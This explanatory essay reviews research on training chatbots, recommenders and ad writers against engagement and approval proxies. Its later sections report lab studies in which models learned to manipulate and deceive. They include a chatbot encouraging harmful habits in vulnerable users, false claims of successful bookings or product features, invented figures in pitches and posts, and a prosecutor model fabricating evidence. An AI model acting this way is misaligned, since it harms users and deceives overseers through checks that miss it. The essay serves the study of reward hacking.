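Meta lets people create AI characters and chat with them on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes fifteen versions of the model behind these characters, all built on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, Meta's openly available language model. Seven versions came before the public launch in July 2024 and eight came after.

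The team aimed to raise two measures of engagement. Breadth is the share of days in the test week on which the average user engaged with the characters. Depth is total engagement, such as messages sent, per user who engaged at all. If one of two users chats every day and sends 70 messages over the week, and the other never chats, breadth is 0.5 and depth is 70.

Neither measure can serve directly as a training target, because nobody can calculate how a small change in the model's parameters would affect next week's activity. Meta instead repeated a cycle:

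1. Engineers sample recent conversations. They filter them for privacy and safety, remove near-duplicates and let no single character supply more than 3 per cent.
2. Trained annotators see two replies to the same conversation and pick the more engaging one. They also flag needless refusals and rewrite poor replies.
3. The main reward model learns to predict the annotators' choices, using the comparison loss given earlier. Smaller models predict what users do, such as continuing the chat within ten minutes or giving a thumbs-up.
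4. In a step called rejection sampling, recent models write several replies to each prompt. The highest-scoring reply becomes a training example if its score exceeds a threshold.
5. The chatbot learns to imitate these examples, mixed with safety data and Llama's original fine-tuning data. After a short round of training on preference pairs, reinforcement learning makes high-scoring replies more likely.
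6. The new version goes into a seven-day A/B test, usually with 10 per cent of traffic in each group. Conversations with the released model then supply the next sample.

The main reward therefore predicted what annotators would find engaging, and Meta relied on the live tests to find out whether users agreed.

The cycle has to repeat because the reward model goes out of date quickly. When Nie and colleagues tested reward models on later batches of live chats with annotators, the models picked the preferred reply only 50 to 55 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing. Retraining on a new batch raised accuracy on that batch to between 63 and 67 per cent. In an A/B test, training the chatbot by reinforcement learning on prompts from the latest model's conversations gave 10.6 per cent more engagement depth than the same training on older prompts.

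### Eight releases and one failure

The table compares each released version with the one before it. The win rate is how often the reward model scored the new version's reply higher than the old version's reply to the same prompt. Meta calculated it separately for real users' prompts and its internal testers' prompts.

| Version | Breadth | Depth | Win rate, user traffic | Win rate, internal traffic |
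|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.4% | +3.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 | +1.7% | +1.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | +0.05% | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| 15 | +0.4% | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

Seven of the eight versions raised breadth, seven raised depth, and six raised both. Five of the gains on each measure were statistically significant.

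Version 12 had the highest win rate on user traffic, but depth of engagement fell among users who chatted with it. The fall was statistically significant, with a confidence interval of about −5.6 to −0.2 per cent. Nie and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning had pushed the chatbot towards replies the reward model could not judge reliably. Laboratory experiments have plotted this effect, called over-optimisation, as a curve. Meta noticed the fall because it measures engagement in every test, but engagement is itself a proxy, and Meta had no equivalent check for a version that raised engagement at users' expense.

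Milder signs of the same problem appeared before launch. Human judges preferred each new version to its predecessor only 50.2 to 52.5 per cent of the time, while the reward model preferred it 53.6 to 57.6 per cent of the time. On average, the reward model's margin over an even split was about five times as large as the humans'. Part of this difference is probably noise, since judges who often disagree produce win rates close to 50 per cent even when one model is better.

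After version 12, Meta decided that win rates should stay below 65 per cent, ideally around 60, and began to treat a large gap between win rates on user and internal traffic as a warning. The evidence for the 65 per cent cap is thin. Nie and colleagues write that versions 13 to 15 kept to it, but their appendix gives version 14 a win rate of 68.1 per cent on user traffic, and that version had the largest gain in breadth. Version 11 had also exceeded 65 per cent and done well. The traffic gap distinguishes version 12 more clearly, at 27 points compared with no more than 11 for any other release, but one failure is too few to establish either rule.

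The gains can't all be attributed to training against the reward model. Version 9 introduced images on request, and Nie and colleagues credit this feature with a 1.7 per cent gain in breadth, that version's entire improvement. In version 10 the chatbot began to send images unprompted, which they call the primary driver of engagement for that release. Rejection sampling also drew on replies from a series of larger models with 405 billion parameters, so the released model was partly trained to copy more capable ones.

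### Why a thumbs-up makes a poor reward

Meta also considered rewarding the chatbot directly for predicted user reactions. In a small study, predictions that users would keep chatting or give a thumbs-up mostly agreed with the main reward model. Both predictions rose from version 7 to version 12, so they seem to have given no warning of version 12's failure. Nie and colleagues found four biases that made these predictors easy to exploit.

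| Source of bias | What users did | What the predictor learned |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed feedback | Ignored helpful clarifying questions and rewarded the final answer | To prefer long answers to questions |
| End of the conversation | Gave a thumbs-up near the end, where flattery and good wishes are common | To prefer flattery |
| Different uses | Approved at different rates in, for example, romantic role-play and image generation | To recognise the kind of chat instead of judging the reply |
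| Earlier turns | Showed their mood earlier in the conversation | To score that mood instead of the latest reply |

The delayed and end-of-conversation reactions resemble position bias in search, because a reply's chance of approval depends on where it appears as well as on its quality. Nie and colleagues link the preference for flattery to the sycophantic GPT-4o update. They don't report how much each bias distorted the predictions, so it's unclear whether correcting for the biases, as search engineers do for position, would have been enough. Meta instead used the two predictors only as extra scores when choosing examples in rejection sampling, which exploits their errors less than reinforcement learning does.

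Drift can also come from the training conversations. Nie and colleagues hid all emojis from the reward model so that it could not reward them, but the average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 steps of reinforcement learning. The researchers attribute this to the conversation histories in the prompts, because a language model tends to copy the style of earlier turns. Removing the reward for emojis did not prevent the increase, so Meta also edits the prompts.

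### General ability, instructions and user benefit

Meta used standard tests to check for forgetting. The table gives scores in per cent for the original Llama model, an early version, the last version before launch and a late version.

| Test | Original Llama | Version 2 | Version 7 | Version 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 68.0 | 35.4 | 50.5 | 58.7 |
| Short programming tasks (MBPP) | 86.0 | 65.2 | 66.6 | 55.8 |
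| General knowledge (MMLU) | 83.6 | 72.3 | 79.5 | 84.5 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 87.5 | 59.2 | 84.8 | 86.7 |

Nie and colleagues highlight the rise in instruction following from 59.2 to 84.8 per cent. But the original model scored 87.5, so most of this gain restored an ability that early fine-tuning had damaged. The mathematics score also dropped early and then partly recovered. It fell from 68.0 to a much lower score in version 2, recovered to 50.5 by version 7, and continued to rise after launch. If optimising for engagement steadily reduced general ability, later versions should have done worse. Programming is the exception, because its score fell by 14 points between versions 8 and 14, though a user chatting with a fictional character may never notice that loss.

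The characters did become better at staying in role. In mildly adversarial chats judged by a language model, the share of replies that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6 per cent in version 2 to 5.8 per cent in version 8. On a broader set of prompts, it fell from about 27 to 16 per cent by version 15. Annotators had marked and corrected such errors while judging engagement, so the improvement came partly from a target other than engagement.

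None of this shows that users benefited. Meta's stated goal was engagement, and in its A/B tests it counted activity over seven days but did not ask people whether they were glad of the time they spent. People may chat for longer because they enjoy it or, as in the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, because they find it hard to stop. The share of replies with a positive tone rose from 47 to 63 per cent between versions 1 and 8, which could mean that the characters became friendlier or that they flattered people more. Nie and colleagues list preachiness, refusals and repetition among their response measures, but not sycophancy.

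### When a ranking model supplies the reward

Online shops face a related problem with recommenders that, like those in the ORBIT experiments, learn by imitation to generate the code of a user's next item. Each code runs from a broad category to a particular item. The shop usually also has an older ranking model, trained on years of clicks and orders, that scores finished candidates. An obvious next step is to train the recommender further with the ranker's scores as the reward.

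In a common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the recommender generates a group of candidates for each user and the ranker gives each one a score r. Training then makes each candidate more or less likely according to

A = (r − average r in the group) / (standard deviation of r in the group)

If three candidates score 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, their values of A are −1.22, 0 and 1.22. Scores of 0.199, 0.200 and 0.201 give the same values, apart from the effect of a tiny constant in the denominator. The method can therefore turn the ranker's random errors into strong training signals when the candidates are about equally good.

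The ranker's scores for unfamiliar items are a more serious problem. The ranker learned from logs, which contain only items that the shop had shown to people. Its scores for popular products are based on plenty of evidence, but its scores for new or rarely shown products are closer to guesses. Reinforcement learning trains the recommender to find whatever scores highest, including items the ranker overrates. The ranker can also underrate a niche product that the user wanted and place a popular distraction above it.

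Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Loss Balancing for Noise-Robust GRPO in Generative Recommendation*, measured how useful such a ranker was at the Chinese retailer JD.com. The recommender generated 50 candidates per user, and the researchers recorded the position of the item the user chose next in both the recommender's order and the ranker's.

| Cases | Places gained by using the ranker's order | Share of cases |
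|---|---|---|
| All | 0.5 | 100% |
| Recommender unsure | 11.4 | 42.2% |
| Recommender unsure and ranker discriminating well | 23.2 | 11.6% |

With 128 candidates, which included more unfamiliar items, the ranker ordered them slightly worse on average than the recommender did. Xu and colleagues infer that the ranker helps a lot, but only in some cases.

Part of this contrast comes from how they chose the cases. "Unsure" means that the recommender placed the right item outside its top third, at position 30 on average. Shuffling the candidates at random would move such an item to about position 25, a gain of roughly 5 places. The ranker's gain of 11.4 is well above that, so it does contribute something. The gain of 23.2 is weaker evidence of this, because "discriminating well" requires the ranker to place the right item in its own top third, which guarantees a gain.

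### Using the ranker selectively

Xu and colleagues built these conditions into a training method called AdaGRPO. Every example contributes to imitation, but the ranker's reward counts only when the recommender is unsure and the ranker passes a test. To pass, the ranker must place the user's actual choice in the top third of the group and put five items generated for other users near the bottom. The loss for each example is

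L = L(imitation) + λ × α × L(reward)

where λ is a fixed weight and α is 1 if both conditions hold and 0 otherwise.

| Training | User's next item in the top ten | Codes that match no valid item |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 11.01% | 0.08% |
| Ranker's reward only | 10.39% | 0.89% |
| Both, with fixed weights | 11.06% | 0.59% |
| Both, with AdaGRPO | 11.63% | 0.27% |

Training on the reward alone raised the ranker's click score for the top ten from 0.198 to 0.216, but the recommender got worse at finding the items users chose. The lower hit rate alone doesn't prove that the recommendations were worse, since users might have liked suggested items that the shop never displayed. The elevenfold rise in invalid codes is stronger evidence that they were.

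AdaGRPO made almost no difference in the hardest fifth of cases for the original recommender, where the hit rate was 2.49 per cent, compared with 2.48 per cent under fixed weights. The method prevents some of the damage from a bad reward, but it does little to improve recommendations of items that neither model predicts well. It also hasn't solved the problem at scale. When Xu and colleagues used more training data with standard GRPO, the recommender increasingly exploited the ranker's errors and its hit rate dropped sharply. They therefore trained on about 175,000 user histories from a single week, while JD.com uses around 100 million for ordinary imitation training.

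In an eight-day live test, AdaGRPO raised a measure of product page views by 0.43 per cent, the click rate by 0.27 per cent and time on the page by 0.23 per cent, all statistically significant increases. An earlier test of the fixed-weight version found no significant change in any of these. The two tests ran in different weeks against different control systems, so they don't directly show that AdaGRPO is better than the fixed-weight version. Xu and colleagues do not report purchases or user ratings for either test.

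### Doing without the ranker

Another JD.com team removed the ranker from training. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *OxygenREC-v2* that the ranker becomes a problem because the recommender receives the same instruction whether the goal is a click or an order, so it never learns which behaviour it should bring about. They therefore add a marker for click, cart or order to the recommender's input, so that it learns to generate different items for each.

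They also replace the ranker's score with a check against the log. The recommender gets a reward when its code matches the code of an item the user actually engaged with, and partial credit for a partial match. Few generated codes match completely, so this reward is sparse. The recommender therefore also learns from the predictions of a teacher, a second copy of itself that is given some of the items the user went on to choose. The deployed model doesn't have this information. Training uses only about 40 per cent of the teacher's predictions, split between those where the teacher is most certain and those where several choices look plausible.

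An unfamiliar item that the ranker overrates can't receive a high reward under this scheme, because only items the user chose count. The data is still biased, though, because the log contains only what JD.com displayed, and a good product that nobody saw receives little or no reward.

| Training | First suggestion correct | Correct item in the top 512 |
|---|---|---|
| Original recommender | 4.62% | 43.24% |
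| Original recommender with the ranker's reward | 5.54% | 43.09% |
| OxygenREC-v2, imitation only | 5.52% | 43.65% |
| OxygenREC-v2, complete | 5.64% | 44.14% |

The ranker's reward improved the first suggestion but not the wider set of candidates. OxygenREC-v2 did slightly better on both, and most of its improvement in the first suggestion appeared with imitation alone. The version trained with the ranker also lacked the behaviour marker, so the reward was not the only difference. JD.com could probably drop the ranker from training without losing accuracy.

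JD.com's live tests provide limited evidence about the replacement for the ranker's reward, because only one of the six tested it. In that test, on a product-page surface, the value of goods sold rose by 4.3 per cent, which was only just statistically significant, and conversion rose by 0.56 per cent, which was not significant. The other five tests covered the new pre-training on different parts of the app. Conversion rose by 1.6 to 4.4 per cent in these tests, with almost no change in clicks in four of them. All six tests lasted between five and eight days and measured only clicks, conversion and sales.

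### Keeping the ranker up to date

Tencent took the opposite approach for adverts in Weixin Channels, its short-video service. In *GPR*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) keep the ranker as the reward and try to make it as current as possible. They copy the live click and conversion predictors into a simulator, along with the budget and targeting rules. The recommender proposes about 40 adverts for each simulated request. Each advert's reward is its expected revenue plus a weighted average of other predictions, such as its chances of a click and a purchase.

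The simulator also generates requests that haven't happened yet. At busy times, it builds one every two hours for each active user from the videos and articles they viewed most recently, so that the recommender can train on current interests and adverts. A further reward for the early parts of the code is based on each user's history. If someone who often responds to phone adverts ignores a particular phone, the recommender can then learn to avoid that phone without avoiding other phones.

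These measures address staleness but provide no evidence about adverts that nobody has seen. An up-to-date ranker still learns from what Tencent chose to display. Zhang and colleagues caution that gains in the simulator do not translate directly into online revenue. Their new reinforcement learning method raised the best simulated value per request from the previous method's 0.67 to 0.76 on a normalised scale. In the corresponding live test, the value of goods sold rose by 0.70 per cent.

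With the first live version, sales rose by 2.97 per cent for adverts no more than three days old and by 1.65 per cent for the rest. This is evidence against the worry that a reward based on past exposure must shut out new items. However, that release replaced Tencent's whole chain of older models, so the gain may have come from the recommender representing the meaning of adverts better. Zhang and colleagues did not check the ranker's accuracy on new adverts separately. They name user experience as one of the interests the system must balance, but their online measures are sales, costs, clicks and conversions.

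### Advertising text trained on clicks

Meta has applied the same idea to writing adverts. Its Text Generation tool suggests variations on an advertiser's text, and the advertiser can accept, edit or ignore them. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes AdLlama, a version of the tool trained to write text that people click on.

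The reward model was trained on past adverts that advertisers had run with several different texts but the same picture, title and target audience. In each pair, the text with the higher click rate counted as preferred. This design removes much of the distortion that the product and picture would cause in a comparison between unrelated adverts. Reinforcement learning then trained the text-writing model to score higher on the reward model, with a KL penalty. An extra penalty on length was added because the model otherwise tended to write too much.

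From 16 February to 25 April 2024, Meta randomly gave 34,849 US advertisers either AdLlama or a model trained only to imitate good adverts. Adverts had a click rate of about 3.3 per cent with AdLlama and 3.1 per cent with the other model, a relative gain of 6.7 per cent (uncertainty range roughly 0.7 to 13 per cent). Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5 per cent more variations, though they made no more adverts overall and their adverts were shown about as often.

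Some of the gain in clicks may have come from the extra variations rather than from better writing. Meta's delivery system favours the variations that perform best, so it has more to choose from when an advertiser supplies more of them, and clicks could rise even if the average AdLlama text was no more attractive. This wouldn't matter to an advertiser who only wants clicks, but it means the result doesn't show how much the training improved the writing.

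Jiang and colleagues describe the higher click rate as a substantial improvement in advertisers' return on investment, but they did not measure returns. They acknowledge that they used clicks as a proxy for purchases, which were too rare to train on reliably. If purchases per click fell by only 6.3 per cent, advertisers would get no extra sales from the 6.7 per cent increase in clicks. Mercari's tap-trained recommendations produced a much larger fall, though in a different setting. A ten-week test with this many advertisers might have detected such a fall, but the main results do not include purchases.

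They also didn't test whether AdLlama's texts described products accurately or whether readers who clicked found what they expected, and they didn't measure returned goods, complaints or hidden adverts. Clearer writing and exaggerated promises could both have raised the click rate, and the reward model would have given them the same score if they drew the same number of clicks.

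## Laboratory experiments with language models trained for approval, sales and persuasion

Meta could judge version 12 of its chatbot only by engagement, which is itself a proxy. In a laboratory, researchers can choose the reward and measure the goal separately, for instance by checking whether a product has the feature that a chatbot promised. These experiments are somewhat less realistic, because most of the users, voters and jurors in them are also language models.

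### The rise and fall of the true score

By 2022, engineers had often seen chatbots get worse as their reward kept rising, but human labels cost too much for anyone to plot the effect carefully. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers and called its score the gold score. They used its labels on 100,000 pairs of answers to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a version of GPT-3 with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

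They optimised in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n sampling, in which the chatbot writes n answers and the proxy picks one. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gain in gold score closely followed

R = d × (α − βd) for best-of-n

R = d × (α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

Here α reflects how quickly optimisation improves the answers at first, and β how strongly over-optimisation lowers the score. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak gain is 1.25 and requires choosing from about 1,400 answers. Choosing from 60,000 would reduce the gain to 1.16, even though the proxy would score the chosen answers higher. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up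 to 60,000.

Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the gold score peaked higher and fell more slowly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, a proxy of any size was barely better than guessing. A chatbot with 6 billion parameters gained less than the smaller one, but its score peaked at almost the same distance. Adding a KL penalty worked like stopping early, since it limited the distance without improving the score at a given distance. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

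The formula may also explain why it helps to replace the reward model regularly, as Meta did. If engineers cover the distance d in k equal stages and train a fresh reward model before each one, the predicted extra gain is β × d × log k, assuming α and β stay the same.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, meaning that the answers become less and less like those the proxy learned from. The gold model imitates human labellers, who may themselves prefer answers that only look good, and the curves don't measure this further source of loss.

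Later work supports the general shape of the curve more than the exact formula. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that train a chatbot directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's judgements as a stand-in for the true score. The reinforcement learning formula fitted these methods too, with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL divergence, but a quadratic curve in d fitted about as well. Over-optimisation therefore occurs even without a separate reward model. Correcting for answer length didn't prevent it and may have made it worse.

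Gao and colleagues had found no clean formula for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, answers vary in quality according to a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the data contain M comparisons and the chatbot can move a KL distance of at most K, the average gain in quality cannot exceed

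σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. The second limit arises because M comparisons can involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The best of N random draws from a normal distribution lies at most about √(2 log N) standard deviations above average. Data therefore bring steeply diminishing returns. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises √(log M) by only 41 per cent. Once K exceeds roughly log(pM), moving the chatbot further brings no benefit, so a company with little preference data should stop sooner.

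To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in the peak gain and log M explained 99.0 per cent, so these results barely distinguish the two formulas. Growth in proportion to M fitted far worse, at 57.1 per cent. With larger proxies, √(log M) fitted best by a clearer margin. The theorem sets a ceiling on the gain but doesn't explain why the true score falls after its peak. The researchers also selected or reweighted finished answers instead of training a chatbot, and they have not yet tested the formula on human preferences.

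### A chatbot that finds its vulnerable users

In those experiments, the reward came from a stand-in for a paid annotator. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) instead trained a chatbot on the approval of its users, who were played by other language models. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta chatbot that had already gone through safety training. The simulated users rated its messages from 1 to 10. In each round, the researchers trained the chatbot towards its highest-rated conversations and away from its lowest-rated ones. They designed four settings in which honest or careful answers would often get lower ratings.

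| Setting | What users rewarded | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for a harmful wish, such as drinking | To encourage the wish |
| Booking a ticket with a faulty tool | Not hearing about the error | To claim that the booking had worked, or to talk the user out of it |
| Advice on trying something risky | Trying it, which the simulation made enjoyable | To leave out the risks |
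| Political questions | Agreement | To endorse even extreme views |

The original chatbot behaved well except in some of its advice on risky choices. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and grew more extreme. Versions of Google's Gemma 2 with up to 27 billion parameters showed the same pattern.

Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy-style experiment with a mixed population, because it is unrealistic to assume that every user rewards bad advice. Most users rated sound advice highly, and as few as 2 per cent rewarded the chatbot for encouraging a harmful habit. The chatbot learned to encourage the habit in this minority while treating everyone else properly.

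Training on ratings can teach a model to target vulnerable users even when they are a tiny minority. Suppose that encouraging a bad habit raises the rating by 5 points with a vulnerable user and lowers it by 5 with anyone else. If 2 per cent of users are vulnerable, encouraging everyone lowers the average rating by 4.8 points, while encouraging only the vulnerable raises it by 0.1. Training therefore rewards the model for telling the two groups apart. Because the average rating hardly moves, a company that watched only the average would be unlikely to notice.

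The chatbot could recognise vulnerable users from background notes about each person, which resemble the memory that commercial chatbots keep of earlier conversations. One note described a smoker who tends to follow suggestions without questioning them. The effect persisted even when the notes no longer mentioned gullibility.

Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language didn't reveal the problem. When 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the trained chatbot scored the same as the original. Williams and colleagues then mixed ordinary safety examples into the training, which made up 75 per cent of the data in some runs. This did little to reduce the harmful advice but improved the test scores, so it could have given developers false confidence.

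The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini remove conversations it judged harmful before the chatbot learned from them. In the booking task, this stopped the chatbot from lying about failed bookings, but it learned to discourage people from booking at all, which is harder to spot. Reading the chatbot's reasoning might not have helped either, because when the researchers let it think in writing before replying, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

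### Satisfaction before and after the outcome

People often have to rate advice before they know how it will turn out. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, measured how such ratings affect a chatbot that gives shopping advice. The chatbot could see the prices and eight features of three products. The customer had a requirement, such as 8K resolution for a television, and had to ask the chatbot about it.

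This set-up allows a simple score for user utility. A customer who buys nothing scores 0, and one who buys a product that lacks the required feature scores −1. Otherwise the score is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so someone who pays £500 when £400 would have been enough scores 0.8.

Researchers had Llama-3.1-70B play a customer and choose the better of two conversations, then trained smaller Llama models on its choices. When it chose right after the conversation, satisfaction with the trained chatbot rose but utility fell below zero. One chatbot trained this way told a customer that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. When the simulated customer chose only after finding out whether its purchase met the requirement, satisfaction and utility both rose. Making a false promise no longer helps the chatbot get a better rating if the rating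 depends on what the product does.

Liang and colleagues then tested both kinds of chatbot on 200 people recruited online. Each participant received a shopping requirement, questioned one of the chatbots, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

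| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| First rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Customers' first satisfaction ratings, given at the end of the chat, are almost identical across these chatbots. A company that compared the chatbots on those ratings would not have detected that one left its customers worse off on average than if they had bought nothing. For that chatbot, the first rating had no significant correlation with utility.

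This is unusually direct evidence of lost user utility, because real people made the decisions and then learned the facts. However, they shopped for an assigned requirement, didn't spend their own money, and read answers the chatbots had written in advance. The test also covered only ten scenarios. With many real purchases, buyers take months to find the faults, which are less clear-cut than a missing feature. A company could copy this remedy most easily where it soon learns the outcome, for example from returned goods. Liang and colleagues suggest simulating the outcome when waiting for it is impractical.

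### Training for sales, votes and likes

A company may also train a model to win customers from its rivals. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, write sales pitches for products, speeches for candidates and social media posts about news articles. For each pitch, speech or post, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model to imitate the winning version. In a variant called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the simulated people's reasons. They always instructed the model to stay faithful to the source material.

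GPT-4o checked about a thousand new texts per task for deception. In the sales task it looked for unfair or deceptive practices, and in the other two it looked for numbers that didn't appear in the source. The table gives the results for text feedback. The gain is the percentage of wins for the trained model against the original model, minus 50.

| Task and model | Gain (percentage points) | Deceptive texts before | Deceptive texts after |
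|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | +0.5 | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | +5.9 | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | +3.0 | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | +4.9 | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | +7.5 | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | +2.4 | 7.78% | 5.53% |

Deception rose in five of the six cases. The largest increase was in Qwen's social media posts, where the share with invented numbers nearly tripled. One post put the death toll of a bombing at 80 when the article reported at least 78. The share of election speeches with populist language also rose, from 26.7 to 29.9 per cent for Qwen and from 23.0 to 25.0 per cent for Llama.

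The paper's best-known figures make the effect look more uniform than it was. The abstract pairs a 6.3 per cent increase in sales with a 14.0 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but these come from different training methods. For Llama, one method raised sales by 6.3 points and deception by 5.7 per cent, while another raised sales by 5.9 points and deception by 14.0 per cent. The election figures come from different models. In social media, the abstract's 7.5 per cent gain and 188.6 per cent rise in disinformation come from the same trained model, but Llama's disinformation fell in the same task.

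The evidence from sales is particularly weak. Llama's increase was three or four extra pitches in about a thousand. El and Zou ran the GPT-4o check three times, and in two runs it flagged the same share of Llama's pitches before and after training with text feedback. The increases in election disinformation and in Qwen's social media posts are large enough to take more seriously. However, a rule that flags any new number will miss many kinds of deception and may flag some harmless figures.

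### Training a prosecutor to persuade

False claims are easier to count when a model argues from a fixed set of facts. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) used records of 1,221 criminal trials at the Old Bailey in London between 1674 and 1913. A model acting as prosecutor received the evidence in a case and had three turns to persuade a juror to convict. After each turn, the juror, played by the larger model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, gave a probability that the defendant was guilty. The prosecutor's reward was the total rise in that probability, plus a small bonus for using the right format.

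The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters to act as prosecutors. The juror initially put the probability of guilt at 50 per cent or, if stubborn, at 10 per cent. Before training, the smaller prosecutor raised the stubborn juror's estimate by an average of 49 percentage points and the larger one by 37. After 100 training steps, both raised it by 86 points, to 96 per cent.

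The prosecutors also invented more evidence. Against the stubborn juror, fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. Distorting real evidence and telling the juror what to believe also became much more common. In the case of a sailor whose bag had been stolen, a trained prosecutor cited "a public-house surveillance video" and told the judge that the probability of guilt was now over 90 per cent. The researchers listed 11 misaligned strategies, and the average number of different ones used per trial rose by more than a quarter. Fabrication also increased in two tasks not used in training, selling a house viewing and giving nutrition advice.

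To find out why these tactics spread, Wei and colleagues analysed 8,800 sets of arguments, allowing for differences between cases, models and instructions. The tactics most closely linked to a large change in the juror's opinion included inventing evidence, distorting it and dictating beliefs, but also logical argument and other legitimate methods. The reward didn't distinguish between them, so training could favour whichever was easiest to find.

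When asked whether particular invented claims were true, later versions of the prosecutors accepted more of the same claims than earlier versions did, so not all the fabrications were deliberate lies. But after a prosecutor learned to recognise invented evidence almost perfectly, it still used misaligned tactics about as often as before.

Telling the prosecutor which tactics to avoid and training it beforehand on examples of clean arguments both worked at first, but the effect faded once reinforcement learning began. The most successful remedy combined the two with a penalty of 0.3 for each misaligned tactic that the judge model detected, enough for a single invented document to cancel out a 30-point gain in the juror's belief. The results after 200 steps, with clean examples written by the more capable model GPT-5.4-mini, were as follows:

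| Prosecutor | Change in misaligned tactics | Change in persuasiveness |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | −72.1% | +31.0% |
| 8 billion parameters | −60.5% | +48.5% |

Training without a safeguard had raised persuasiveness by about 76 and 132 per cent. The remedy therefore kept roughly two-fifths of the improvement, though this comparison is loose because the prosecutors started from different instructions and examples. The penalty reduced coercive tactics more than it reduced false or distorted evidence, and such evidence is the greater worry for anyone who wants to use the model in sales.

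### Whether simulated people behave like real ones

One objection to most of these experiments is that a language model may approve of things that a person would reject. The Old Bailey juror is an extreme case. Its instructions said that any evidence the prosecutor revealed was true, so it had no reason to question a surveillance video in a historical trial. A human juror would probably have rejected the video. The six fabrications per trial show what training does when fabrication carries no risk, but they would be a poor guide to what it does when the audience can check the evidence.

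The audience members in El and Zou's main experiment had short biographies, some taken from films, including those of Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a washed-up actor from *Galaxy Quest*. When the researchers replaced the biographies with ordinary details such as age, income and education, training still increased approval, but the harm was different.

| Average change after training | Audience with biographies | Audience with demographic details |
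|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | +29.1% | +18.0% |
| Populism in elections | +9.8% | +19.3% |
| Disinformation in elections | +25.4% | 0.0% |
| Disinformation on social media | +71.1% | +9.2% |
| Encouragement of unsafe acts on social media | +22.1% | −5.7% |

El and Zou conclude that the increases in populism and misrepresentation are robust, while the other increases depend on how researchers describe the audience. That seems fair for populism, but the increase in misrepresentation is less certain because few sales pitches were deceptive.

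El and Zou also tested whether real people liked the trained model's writing. In 925 choices between two product descriptions, people preferred the one from the trained Llama model 56.2 per cent of the time, very close to the 55.9 per cent in the simulation. The agreement is encouraging, but the significance test treated the choices as independent even though they came from only 38 people. The test also measured only the gain in appeal, so it doesn't show whether people would have noticed the false claims. El and Zou acknowledge that real users can draw on outside knowledge and penalise fabrications, which might reduce the harm.

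The shopping experiment gives some reason to doubt that users would do so in time. Participants at first rated the misleading chatbot as highly as the honest one, because they couldn't check its answers until the researchers told them the facts. Simulated customers had made the same mistake during training. This suggests that when users can't see the relevant facts, researchers can identify the incentive correctly with a simulation that isn't very lifelike.

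Williams and colleagues accept that parts of their simulation are unrealistic, such as a booking tool that always fails. But they say they wanted to show that manipulation can emerge, not how often it does, and that their argument holds even if only a small minority of users reward harmful answers. The experiments by Cheng and colleagues, in which people preferred a chatbot that took their side, make such a minority plausible. It is less certain that a real chatbot could identify these users from ordinary conversations, where the clues would be fainter and the ratings much rarer.

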